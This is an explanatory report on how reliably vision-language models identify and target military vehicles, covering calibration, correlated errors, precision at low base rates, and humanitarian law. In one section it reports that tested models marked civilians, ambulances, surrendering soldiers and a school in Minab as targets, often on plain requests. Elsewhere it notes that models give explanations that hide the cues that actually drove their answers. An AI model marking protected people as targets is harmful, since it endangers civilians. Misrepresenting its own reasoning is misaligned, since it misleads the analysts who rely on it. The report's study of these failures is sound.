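Both models are clearly biased towards "destroyed". The smaller model's nine errors on vehicle type are split as evenly as possible, as guessing would produce. The larger model's six errors on type suggest a bias (P = 0.03), but eight classes form 28 pairs, so one or two would fall below 0.05 by chance even if every error were random.

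The comparison has to allow for differences in class size. In the invented matrix in the opening section, the system labelled 9 of 30 carriers as tanks and 3 of 20 tanks as carriers. If both classes had the same error rate, each of the 12 errors would have a 60 percent chance of being a mislabelled carrier, because 30 of the 50 vehicles are carriers. Nine or more of the errors would then be mislabelled carriers 23 percent of the time, so chance could easily produce an imbalance that looks like bias.

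The column totals can also reveal a bias toward certain labels. *When VLMs Meet Image Classification* found that Qwen assigned the labels "bird" and "cat" too often, while another model, Janus, overused "horse". In a confusion matrix for vehicles, a "T-72" column total far higher than the number of T-72 images would suggest a similar bias.

An even split doesn't rule out systematic error. If a model labels every howitzer seen from the front as a tank, and every tank seen from behind as a howitzer, the two error counts may be equal even though each error is predictable. The calculation also assumes that the images are independent, but twelve frames of one misread vehicle are closer to one observation than to twelve.

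The best way to check whether an error is systematic is to repeat the test on new images. In a first sample of 100 images, Zhou and colleagues found that the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL did worse than the 2-billion one. After they added another 100, the two scored 30.9 and 31.0 percent. But the models' ranking by how often they invented species names was the same in two separately drawn sets of images, so it more likely reflects a real difference.

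### Repeated looks at the same vehicle

In the opening section's example, a model choosing between two names was wrong a fifth of the time, independently in each image. A majority of five is wrong when three, four or five of them are wrong:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058, or 5.8 percent.

If instead the model always misreads the same fifth of the vehicles, the majority vote is still wrong 20 percent of the time. In practice, the model is likely to make a mix of random and systematic errors. The middle row of the table assumes that it always misnames 10 percent of the vehicles and makes enough random errors on the rest to keep the single-frame error rate at 20 percent.

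| Source of the 20 percent error | Majority of five wrong (%) | Wrong when all five agree (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors only | 5.8 | 0.1 |
| Half systematic, half random | 11.0 | 17 |
| Systematic errors only | 20 | 20 |

As the last column shows, five identical answers are almost certainly right if errors are random, but about one unanimous answer in six is wrong if half the error is systematic. This is because systematic errors repeat across all five answers.

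Adding frames reduces only random errors. If all errors are random, a majority vote over 15 frames is wrong 0.4 percent of the time, but in the mixed case its error rate can't fall below 10 percent, because the model always misnames that share of vehicles. A view from another side is more useful than more frames from the same side, because it may remove the condition that causes the error.

### When several models agree

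Asking several models has the same limitation if they make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each choose between two names and are each wrong 20 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4 percent of the images, and when they agree, they are wrong 6 percent of the time. If both are wrong on 12 percent of the images, the error rate when they agree rises to 14 percent. If they always fail on the same images, it is 20 percent, the same as for one model alone.

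Models trained on similar data could well share errors, because mostly the same vehicles would be rare or famous in each training set. No published study seems to have measured this for military vehicles. The clearest example in overhead images is the ferry terminal in GEOBench-VLM, which 12 of 13 models labelled a harbour. Anthropic's pub photograph is a partial example, because two models from the same company fixed on the same wrong pub but gave different final answers.

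Abdallah and colleagues report a preference for famous answers in every family of language models they tested, but their evidence is mixed. Part of it is a correlation between choosing a famous option and being wrong. In those questions, every wrong option was more famous than the right one, so the correlation would appear even if the models had no preference for famous answers.

A fairer comparison uses two versions of the same questions, one with wrong options that are all more famous than the right answer and one with wrong options that are all less famous. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 59 percent with the more famous options and 67 percent with the less famous ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55 and 65 percent. However, four smaller open models did as well or slightly better with the more famous options. The two commercial models therefore plausibly share a preference for famous names, but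 the results don't show that all models have it.

The two Gemma models made some of the same errors on military vehicles. They labelled 17 and 12 of the same 20 intact vehicles as destroyed, so both mislabelled at least nine of the same vehicles. If an analyst had used one Gemma model to check the other, it would have confirmed at least nine false reports of destruction. Both Qwen models labelled all 20 vehicles correctly, so either would have contradicted all of those reports. The sample is small, but it suggests that a model from a different family makes a better check. Accuracy scores alone don't show how much two models' errors overlap, so a tester has to compare their answers image by image.

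## Can the model's explanation or confidence reveal a mistake?

A vision-language model's explanation or stated confidence may reveal that it has misidentified a vehicle, but misidentifications often come with plausible explanations and high confidence.

### A carrier and a boat

In the test by Ranasinghe and colleagues, prompting models to describe a vehicle's attributes before labelling it had opposite results in two cases. In one, a model had first called a personnel carrier in a thermal image a tank, and the prompt led it to correct the label.

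However, when GPT-4o called a tank in simulated rain a boat, the same kind of prompt produced an explanation that read as smoothly as a correct one would. GPT-4o cited the surrounding water, a "curved hull" and a dark outline against lighter water that it said had the typical shape of a boat. The rain images came from a simulator's desert terrain, so the "water" was presumably rain and blur. The explanation made the mistake easier to catch than the bare label "boat" would have, but only for a reader who knew that the scene was a desert.

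### Does reasoning first improve the label?

The table shows how the reasoning prompt changed accuracy on military vehicles at 1 kilometre when the models had to choose from a fixed list.

| Model | Direct answer (%) | With reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.3 | 73.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.7 | 73.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.9 | 72.5 |
| CogVLM | 60.8 | 68.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 60.8 | 53.8 |
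| Phi-3.5-Vision | 56.8 | 51.5 |
| MiniCPM-Llama3 | 48.5 | 46.1 |
| InternVL2-8B | 47.3 | 40.4 |

With reasoning, nine of the 13 models improved at 1 kilometre when choosing from a list, and four got worse. The same four also got worse at 2 kilometres. When the models named the vehicle freely, reasoning raised all 13 scores at 1 kilometre, but the scoring rule for free answers rewards consistent wording, so part of that rise may have nothing to do with accuracy. CLIP, which cannot write any reasoning, still gained a point with the list, so small differences in these figures mean little.

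Reasoning has given worse results in studies of other look-alike objects. In *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, Zhu, Su and Liu (2026) tested five small open models on aircraft, cars, flowers and pets. Reasoning lowered every model's average accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 54 to 42 percent on aircraft and from 73 to 67 percent on cars, but rose from 52.5 to 62 percent on pets. In a training experiment, accuracy declined as the researchers forced the model to reason for longer. Training on reasoning written by GPT-4o also gave worse results than training on answers alone, so poor-quality reasoning was not the only cause.

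One likely cause is that models rely less on the image as they write more text. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that models' remarks questioning their own logic were most common midway through the reasoning, while remarks about rechecking the image became steadily rarer. Reasoning helped with mathematics but lowered object-counting accuracy by an average of 4.8 percent. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) calls the declining attention to the image "visual forgetting" and reports that showing the image again at intervals partly corrects it.

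In the vehicle test, a reasoning prompt helped the large commercial models name vehicles more accurately but made several small models less accurate, so anyone adopting such a prompt needs to test it on the model they plan to use.

### Why a written reason need not be the cause

If a model writes its label before its explanation, the explanation cannot have produced the label. Reasoning written before the label can influence it, but may still omit what determined the answer. Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, point out that a model can go directly from image features to an answer and write the reasoning to justify it. They give examples of correct answers after false descriptions of the image, and of wrong answers after accurate descriptions.

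The clearest evidence comes from experiments that plant a misleading cue and check whether the explanation mentions it. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) took 50 scenes in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B had correctly identified the colour of a polygon, then added marks to the image suggesting that a wrong option was correct. The model chose that option in 44 scenes, and its explanation didn't mention the marks in 40 of those. In one example, it simply reported that a purple polygon was red.

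When the researchers also added a misleading text hint, the model made more errors, choosing the wrong option in 49 scenes, but its explanations mentioned the cues more often, with only six mentioning neither. In a comparison on 40 scenes, asking the model to give visual evidence and acknowledge any cues reduced silent errors from six to zero, but it still chose the wrong option 39 times.

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, likewise found that models rarely mention subtle cues in an image, even when trained to reason. In military use, a detector's label drawn beside a vehicle could act as such a cue, although there seems to be no published test of this. Balasubramanian and colleagues also describe models that reason toward one answer and then abruptly give another, which they suggest as a possible warning sign. For the same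 reason, if a model describes a turret at the rear of the hull and then labels the vehicle a "tank", the label would be worth checking.

A model can even describe an image it never received. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images without supplying the images. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other leading models they tested confidently described visual details more than 60 percent of the time on average. The details included specific licence plates, and the wording was indistinguishable from that of descriptions of real images. If a software fault kept a cropped image from reaching the model, the model might still name a vehicle and describe its turret. Testers can check for this by deliberately withholding some images.

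An explanation is most useful when it includes details that someone can check against the image, such as the number of road wheels or the position of the turret. The label deserves less trust if those details are wrong, but it may still be wrong when they are correct, because several vehicles may share the same features.

### What calibration means

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Among all the answers to which it gives 80 percent confidence, about 80 percent should be correct. Testers usually summarise the mismatch as expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers:

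ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Here is an invented example with 100 vehicle names.

| Confidence range (%) | Answers | Average confidence (%) | Correct answers | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–69 | 20 | 60 | 11 | 55 | 5 |
| 70–89 | 30 | 80 | 21 | 70 | 10 |
| 90–100 | 50 | 95 | 40 | 80 | 15 |

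The ECE is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 15 = 11.5 percentage points, or 0.115. The model is overconfident in every bin, and most overconfident in the highest-confidence bin.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help testers find mistakes. This model is right 72 percent of the time, so if it gave every answer 72 percent confidence, its ECE would be zero, but testers couldn't use the confidence to tell which answers were wrong. They therefore also use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly.

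### Three sources of a confidence figure

A model's confidence can be measured from the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer, from a number it writes when asked, or from how often its repeated answers agree. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that word probabilities and stated confidence often diverge, and that combining them gave more reliable estimates. None of the measurements below involved military vehicles.

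A model's stated confidence can stay almost constant even when its accuracy falls sharply. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) tested two small models on photographs of food. Qwen2-VL-2B stated an average confidence between 87 and 90 percent in all 19 image conditions, including severe darkness, where its accuracy fell to 22 percent. Under strong glare, where it made 13 errors in 100 answers, word probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.91 against 0.69 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Ferdous highlights a larger gap on clear images, which is weak evidence because the model made only one error there. In severe darkness, word probabilities did not reliably identify errors either, with an AUROC of 0.62 and a range of uncertainty that included 0.5.

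Training can make stated confidence match accuracy much more closely. *VL-Calibration* (2026) reports that its method cut the ECE of Qwen3-VL models from 0.421 to 0.098. But Yang, Han and colleagues found in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) that the confidence of a model trained this way depended little on its own reasoning. On mathematical questions with images, they replaced one part of the model's written response and measured whether its confidence changed. When they swapped the visual description, confidence barely changed in 82 to 90 percent of cases. That could be reasonable, since the model still had the image and could ignore a false description. But confidence also barely changed in 78 to 89 percent of cases when they swapped the answer itself, which is harder to justify.

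A model can have a low ECE under these conditions if it has learned how often it tends to be right on each kind of question. For vehicles, it would then report high confidence on sharp, close images and lower confidence on distant ones, but its confidence would be little help in judging whether a particular "T-72" label was correct.

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) report in *The Cost of Reasoning* that reasoning makes word probabilities less reliable. By the time the model writes its answer, its reasoning has usually reached that answer, so the answer's words are highly probable whether or not they are correct. To test this, they hid every mention of the final answer in the reasoning and recalculated the probabilities. They scored how well the probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Hiding the answer raised this score from 0.14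 to 0.48, while hiding the same number of random words raised it only to 0.21.

Naming pet breeds is the closest of their tests to naming vehicles. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, which was right 79 percent of the time without reasoning and about 76 percent with it. Self-reported confidence here is the probability the model assigned to "yes" when asked whether it was confident in its answer. Agreement is the share of ten answers that matched the most common one.

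| Measure | ECE, direct | ECE, with reasoning | Ranking score, direct | Ranking score, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | 0.061 | 0.170 | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| Self-reported confidence | 0.198 | 0.260 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| Agreement | 0.143 | 0.103 | 0.53 | 0.26 |

Welch and colleagues recommend using agreement between repeated answers for models that reason, because it usually remained reliable in their tests. With reasoning, agreement became a much better signal on mathematical questions. On pet breeds, its calibration improved but its ranking score halved, and that score also fell in the three other models they tested with and without reasoning. For naming tasks, the best signal in this table is therefore word probabilities or self-reported confidence from a model that answers directly. Agreement also cannot reveal a systematic error, because the model repeats the error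 in every answer.

Calibration varies among newer and larger models. In a test of question answering from text, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6-sol's most confident answers had an average stated confidence of about 98 percent, but only about 82 percent of them were right. Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the ordinary version and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports that larger models are generally better calibrated, but newer ones are not always. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four of the benchmark's question types. These results show that overconfidence is not inevitable, but they are weak evidence about confidence in images because both tests used only text.

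### When the model should decline to answer

A system can use confidence to decide when to withhold a name. It sets a threshold, reports the answers at or above it, and passes the rest to a person or another sensor. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) defines coverage as the share of cases in which the system answers, and risk as the average loss on those cases. If every mistake counts equally, risk is the error rate among the answers given. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if confidence is informative, the error rate. In the invented example of 100 vehicle names, the trade-off is as follows.

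| Threshold (%) | Coverage (%) | Wrong names reported | Accuracy of reported names (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 28 | 72 |
| 70 | 80 | 19 | 76 |
| 90 | 50 | 10 | 80 |

A threshold of 90 percent removes 18 wrong names, but also 32 correct ones. The ten wrong names that remain have confidence as high as many correct names, so a higher threshold may remove more correct names without removing those ten. If all ten came from one systematic error, such as calling a certain howitzer a tank, the system would keep reporting that error with high confidence. A threshold of 90 percent would remove very few answers from a model like GPT-5.6-sol, which gave almost all its answers in the text test at least 90 percent confidence.

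When images are poor, a model's confidence may fall much less than its accuracy, so a confidence threshold that worked in a test on clear images can let through far more errors than expected. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) warns that this can create "a false sense of security".

In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, Fauzan and Surya (2026) added simulated fog to 1,000 outdoor photographs and asked five small open models to identify a marked object from four options. Accuracy fell halfway to chance at a visibility of 12 to 16 metres, roughly the typical distance to the scene. At 2 metres, accuracy was no better than chance, but four of the models still had an average confidence of 68 to 84 percent based on word probabilities, and their average stated confidence was between 61 and 100 percent. The fifth model was underconfident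 even on clear images.

Letting the models decline to answer worked better than relying on their confidence. When Fauzan and Surya added the option "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", the models began choosing it at about the visibility where accuracy fell, or slightly before. One model was slower to use an option that said only "I don't know", so including the reason for declining may help, and it adds only a few words to the prompt.

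This will probably help less when the model confuses two similar vehicles in a clear image. It also doesn't reliably help when only the important part is hidden. When Jin and colleagues covered key details of otherwise intact images with mosaics, the models expressed more doubt in their reasoning but still seldom declined to answer. A T-72 with its turret behind a tree could present the same problem.

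Another approach is to judge the visual evidence for an answer instead of the model's confidence in it. *SIEVES* (2026) trains a separate scorer to do this, and reports up to six times the coverage of methods without such evidence at the same tolerated error rate. The scorer can still be wrong if the evidence fits two vehicles equally well. For example, a close view of road wheels would support "T-72" but also any other tank with the same wheels.

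## What does an error rate mean when most vehicles are civilian?

Tests rarely have the same mix of vehicles as real use. Just over half the images in Rösch and colleagues' test of CLIP showed military vehicles, and half the vehicles in Barkley and colleagues' damage test were wrecks. On an ordinary road, even in a war, nearly every vehicle is a car, van, lorry or tractor. A model with the same error rates as in the test will therefore get a much larger share of its "tank" labels wrong there.

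### Why most "tank" labels can be wrong

Precision depends on the base rate π (the share of vehicles that are tanks), the recall r, and the false-alarm rate f, which is the share of other vehicles that the model labels as tanks. Among N vehicles there are Nπ tanks, and the model finds Nπr of them. The remaining N(1 − π) vehicles produce N(1 − π)f false tanks. Dividing the true tanks by all the "tank" labels removes N:

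precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass a camera and 20 of them are tanks. The model has a recall of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. It labels 18 of the 20 tanks correctly, but it also labels 49 of the other 980 vehicles as tanks. Only 18 of its 67 "tank" labels, or 27 percent, are correct.

Overall accuracy does not show this. The model is right about 949 of the 1,000 vehicles, or 95 percent, while a program that never labeled anything a tank would score 98 percent. The table keeps recall and false alarms the same and changes only the number of tanks.

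| Tanks among 1,000 vehicles | True "tank" labels | False "tank" labels | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95 |
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 82 |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67 |
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 27 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 50 | 2 |

A "tank" label is still evidence. Before the model answers, the odds that a given vehicle is a tank are 20 to 980. The label multiplies those odds by r/f, the share of tanks labeled "tank" divided by the share of other vehicles labeled "tank", which here is 18. This raises the probability from 2 percent to 27 percent, which is high enough to justify having an analyst check the image but too low to trust the label alone.

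Better recall would hardly improve precision, which would rise only to 29 percent even if the model found all 20 tanks. To reach 90 percent precision with the original recall, the model could raise no more than two false alarms among the 980 other vehicles, a rate of 0.2 percent.

Published precision figures also fall when they are recalculated for imagery in which military targets are rare. In Rösch and colleagues' test, CLIP had a precision of 86 percent with the plain label "military vehicle". If only 2 percent of images showed military vehicles, and recall and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, its precision would be 9 percent. Precision with the averaged labels would fall from 99 to 59 percent. MilChat, the model trained on missile sites, flagged 166 images and was right about 164 of them. If one satellite image in a thousand showed such a site, about 4 percent of its flags would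 be right. Even that figure is very uncertain, because two false alarms in 100 civilian images are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of 0.2 to 7 percent, which puts precision between 1 and 25 percent.

The false-alarm rate also varies from place to place, because some civilian vehicles look more like tanks than others. Suppose the 980 civilian vehicles in the example above are 930 cars and vans, of which the model labels 2 percent as tanks, and 50 excavators and other heavy machines, of which it labels 60 percent as tanks. The model then raises the same 49 false alarms. In a town under reconstruction with 830 cars and vans and 150 heavy machines, it would raise 107, and precision would fall to 14 percent.

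If errors were independent, a second "tank" label for the same vehicle would multiply the odds by 18 again and raise the chance that it is a tank to 87 percent. But excavators that the model always misreads as tanks would get the second label too.

### Wrecks and working vehicles

In Barkley and colleagues' damage test, the larger Gemma model identified every wreck but had a false-alarm rate of 60 percent, for an accuracy of 70 percent.

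Now suppose the model inspects 100 vehicles, of which ten are destroyed. It labels all ten as destroyed, but also gives that label to 54 of the 90 intact vehicles. Its accuracy falls to 46 percent, and only 10 of its 64 "destroyed" labels, or 16 percent, are right. After a battle that destroyed nine vehicles in ten, the same model would be 94 percent accurate, so an army that tested it only on a burnt column would overestimate its accuracy where most vehicles are intact.

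Its "operational" labels would be reliable, at least on this evidence, since it gave that label to no wreck. One could also try to correct the count. If q is the share of vehicles that the model labels destroyed, the formula

π = (q − f) / (r − f)

recovers the true share, and with q at 64 percent it duly gives 10 percent. But the 60 percent false-alarm rate comes from 20 vehicles, and the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 36 and 81 percent. If it were 50 percent, the formula would turn the same 64 labels into 28 wrecks instead of 10. A correction this sensitive is of little use until somebody measures the false-alarm rate on far more vehicles.

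Good results on small samples need the same caution. The smaller Qwen model found 19 of the 20 wrecks and labelled no intact vehicle as destroyed. But a model that wrongly labels 14 percent of intact vehicles as destroyed would still have a one-in-twenty chance of making no such errors on a sample of 20. If one vehicle in ten were destroyed, fewer than half of that model's "destroyed" labels would be right.

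A larger test on another subject shows how a single score can hide which kind of error a model tends to make. *Beyond Balanced Accuracy* (2026) compared seven vision-language models on 2,021 power-line parts, of which 766 were defective. The models with 2 billion parameters labelled 60 to 70 percent of the intact parts defective and missed almost no defects. Those with 8 to 27 billion parameters labelled under 5 percent of the intact parts defective but missed 40 to 65 percent of the defects.

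A model that raises many false alarms can have the same balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) as one that misses many defects. A model that flags 65 percent of intact parts as defective and misses no defective ones scores 67.5 percent, as does a model that flags 4 percent of intact parts and misses 61 percent of defective ones. If one part in ten were defective, 15 percent of the first model's warnings would be correct, compared with 52 percent of the second's.

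### Drone scenes and a school in Minab

*Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), published in November by the independent evaluator Vals AI, is the best-known recent test of military image analysis by commercial models. It examined whether models would help select targets, rather than their error rates. The test covered 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026).

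For the drone scenes, the researchers built a 3D computer model of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine. It contained armoured vehicles, soldiers and trenches, but also villages, civilians, journalists, medics and ambulances. They placed almost 200 camera views in it, imitating attack, bomber and observation drones, and asked the AI models to draw boxes around military targets. Some tests used real combat footage (Militarnyi, *AI Against the Rules of War*, 2026).

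Terrill (2026) reports in *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* that about half the models marked targets when simply asked. Militarnyi reports that, on plain requests, Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71 percent of its responses and GPT-6 Astra did so in 6 percent. Vals AI writes that models "often" marked civilians, ambulances, and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated.

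An error rate for ambulances requires the number the models were shown and the number they marked, and "often" gives neither. Readers also need the rate for tanks, because a model that marks 30 percent of both does not distinguish them, whereas one that marks 30 percent of ambulances and 95 percent of tanks does to some extent.

In another exercise, the models marked and ranked targets in real satellite images from 2024 and 2025 of Minab, a city in southern Iran where a girls' school stands beside a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. An American strike hit the school on 28 February 2026. Iran says the strike killed at least 168 people, most of them schoolchildren, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). EconoTimes reports that, on plain requests, Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 22 of 32 trials (69 percent),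 while three OpenAI models never did.

Vals AI states that its study did not specifically measure how accurately the models pick targets, whether their choices would be lawful, or how well they would work in actual American military use. The 69 percent is how often one model marked one building in one place, so it should not be read as the rate at which the model mistakes schools for military sites. Developers' own safety tests are unlikely to supply the missing figures. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) points out that the tests used to decide whether a language model is safe enough to sell leave out international law and military decision support.

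After the study appeared, Anthropic told TechCrunch that the tested uses broke its rules and that it was developing more safeguards. OpenAI said it was working to change its models' behaviour concerning drones.

### Failing to recognise an object and being willing to mark it

A model may draw a box around an ambulance for several reasons. It may have mistaken the ambulance for an army lorry. It may have recognised the ambulance and marked it anyway. Or it may have detected a tank next to the ambulance and put the box in the wrong place. Better training images could help with the first problem but not the second.

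The figures for the school mix recognition with willingness, because a model can mark the school only in a trial where it marks something:

P(school marked) = P(anything marked) × P(school marked | anything marked)

NEWSru.co.il's *ИИ выбирал мирных жителей, скорые и школу в Иране* (2026), a Russian-language account of the study, gives figures for the first factor. On the satellite images, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked at least one target in 6 percent of trials, and Opus 5.5 did so in 92 percent. Dividing 69 by 92 suggests that Opus 5.5 included the school in about three quarters of the trials in which it marked anything. This estimate is rough because the two percentages may come from different sets of trials (92 percent of 32 trials is not a whole number, even allowing for rounding).

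By the same formula, Opus 4.5 cannot have marked the school in more than about 6 percent of comparable trials, even if it misread the picture every time. The newer model could therefore be far better at recognising schools and still mark this one far more often. NEWSru.co.il rightly adds that the increase from 6 to 92 percent measures willingness to name a target, not how often the models chose civilian objects.

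A score of zero is just as ambiguous. If GPT-6 Astra was as reluctant with satellite images as with drone scenes, it would have marked something in only about two of its 32 trials, so never marking the school would be weak evidence that it had recognised a school. A refusal is a good result for anyone worried about misuse, whatever caused it, but an analyst learns almost nothing from it about whether the model can tell a school from a barracks.

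The result for the school also needs to be compared with the results for nearby buildings. A model that marked nearly every large building in the picture would mark the school too, without singling it out as military. If the model marked the school and the buildings inside the base at clearly different rates, that would show it could tell them apart.

In one of the study's exercises, models surveyed a simulated battlefield and reported whether people were visible. Strikes followed the positive reports, and the models then received images of the aftermath. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote in its reasoning that one image looked like "a scene with casualties" and still reported people there. It had recognized the scene correctly, so more accurate vision would not have changed the report.

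The actual strike on Minab seems to have involved another kind of failure. In July, lawmakers were still demanding that the Pentagon release its findings, according to Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In September, the Chinese news site 凤凰网, citing American media, reported in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026) that investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated images and excessive reliance on AI. The school's site had been recorded as military for years, though commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that had no link to the main military intelligence database.

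On this account, the old record served as a base rate, since people who start out nearly certain that a building is military have little reason to examine its walls. Avoiding the error would not have required a sharper picture or a better classifier.

### What the law requires

The main rules are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives at all times, and to direct operations only against military objectives. The United States and Iran have signed the treaty but not ratified it, but the duty to distinguish still binds them as customary law. The customary status of some of the more detailed rules is more contested.

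Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if, by its nature, location, purpose or use, it makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A vision-language model that names vehicles provides evidence mainly about their nature. A tank is military by nature, but a delivery van carrying ammunition may become a military objective through its use, which its appearance doesn't reveal.

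A correct label can therefore still lead to an unlawful attack. Some armies use the M113 personnel carrier as an ambulance, which the treaty protects. The label "M113" is still correct, but the important detail is the red cross on the vehicle's side, which may cover only a few pixels. The treaty also forbids attacks on people who are surrendering or too wounded to defend themselves, whatever vehicle they are in or beside.

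Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the objective is neither civilian nor specially protected. States generally read "feasible" as what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. If a second sensor or a recent photograph is available and there is time to use it, relying on a single label with a precision of 27 percent would be very hard to defend. Those planning or deciding on the attack cannot transfer this duty to software, whatever approval rules their armed forces have.

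Under Article 50, a person must be considered a civilian in cases of doubt. Article 52 has a similar rule for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as schools. If there is doubt whether such an object is contributing to military action, "it shall be presumed not to be so used". The models were asked where the targets are, which starts from the opposite presumption.

The treaty does not specify a percentage at which doubt begins. Human Rights Watch (2026) objects to treating "probabilistic outputs as substitutes for legal assessment", because the law calls for qualitative judgements. The objection has force even against an accurate figure, such as 95 percent precision, because precision describes a large group of labels and leaves out much of what a person could find out about a particular vehicle, such as who is in it and where it is going. Precision is still legally useful,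 because anyone who knows that 73 percent of a system's "tank" labels are wrong can hardly say that one of those labels leaves no doubt.

### Which mistakes cost most

A confusion matrix counts every error once, but the consequences are very unequal.

| True object | Label | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Tractor | Tank | An attack on civilians |
| Ambulance | Personnel carrier | An attack on wounded people and medics |
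| Own side's tank | Enemy tank | An attack on friendly troops |
| Enemy tank | Lorry | Troops meet a tank that they did not expect |
| Intact tank | Destroyed tank | The enemy's strength looks lower than it is |
| Destroyed tank | Intact tank | A second attack on a wreck, perhaps with rescuers nearby |
| T-72 | T-90 | A wrong estimate of which unit is present |

How serious these errors are also depends on how people use the label. If a "tank" label only sends the picture to an analyst, checking the 49 false alarms in the example takes perhaps an hour or two, and the two missed tanks may be the more serious problem. If people act on the label without looking at the picture, the false alarms put 49 civilian vehicles in danger.

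This can reverse the choice between two models, such as the one in the example and a more cautious one with a recall of 70 percent and a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent.

| | Original model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a balanced test (%) | 92.5 | 84.8 |
| Missed tanks (of 20) | 2 | 6 |
| False tanks (of 980) | 49 | 5 |
| Precision (%) | 27 | 74 |

The original model does much better on the balanced test. On the road, however, the cautious model misses four more tanks but raises 44 fewer false alarms, so it is the better choice unless a missed tank is at least 11 times as bad as a false alarm. A missed tank might be that much worse for a convoy's warning system, where a false alarm means a short delay, but this is hard to imagine for labels that might lead to an attack.

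Weighting each kind of error in a formula makes the assumptions visible, but it cannot make an unlawful attack lawful. The duty to distinguish prohibits a deliberate attack on a civilian car, however many tanks are destroyed.

### Could models reduce human mistakes?

People also misidentify what they see. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children and an aid worker who had loaded water jugs into his car. In April 2024 Israeli forces struck a visibly marked convoy of the charity World Central Kitchen. The legal journal Just Security lists both cases. The formula for precision applies to human observers too, and a tired observer watching a road full of civilian traffic may well have a false-alarm rate above 5 percent. The fair standard for a model is therefore how well people identify vehicles without it.

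Supporters argue that software can check more sources in the time available. Palantir, the company behind the Pentagon's Maven system, has demonstrated software that combines data from several sources to identify civilians in or near buildings proposed as targets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes the demonstration and suggests that AI could make vetting faster and more accurate. Minab gives this argument some support, since a program that compared the old record with recent images, or found the analyst's 2019 note, might have flagged the problem.

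The Minab strike also raises the counterargument that adding software can leave people worse off if they check less because they believe the software is checking. According to 凤凰网, some staff at US Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information, while Palantir's spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence. How much AI contributed to the strike remains disputed, and Just Security considered it unclear.

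The most relevant test for vehicles is the one in which both Qwen models rejected all 15 of a detector's false "tank" labels. Suppose one of them reviewed the 67 "tank" labels in the example. A perfect record on 15 is compatible with a true rejection rate as low as 82 percent, so up to nine of the 49 false labels might remain. If the model also confirmed all 18 real tanks, precision would rise from 27 percent to at least 67 percent. But the test included no real tanks, so it doesn't show how many of the 18 the model would wrongly reject. The false labels in the test also came from a detector, and a person's mistakes may be harder to catch.

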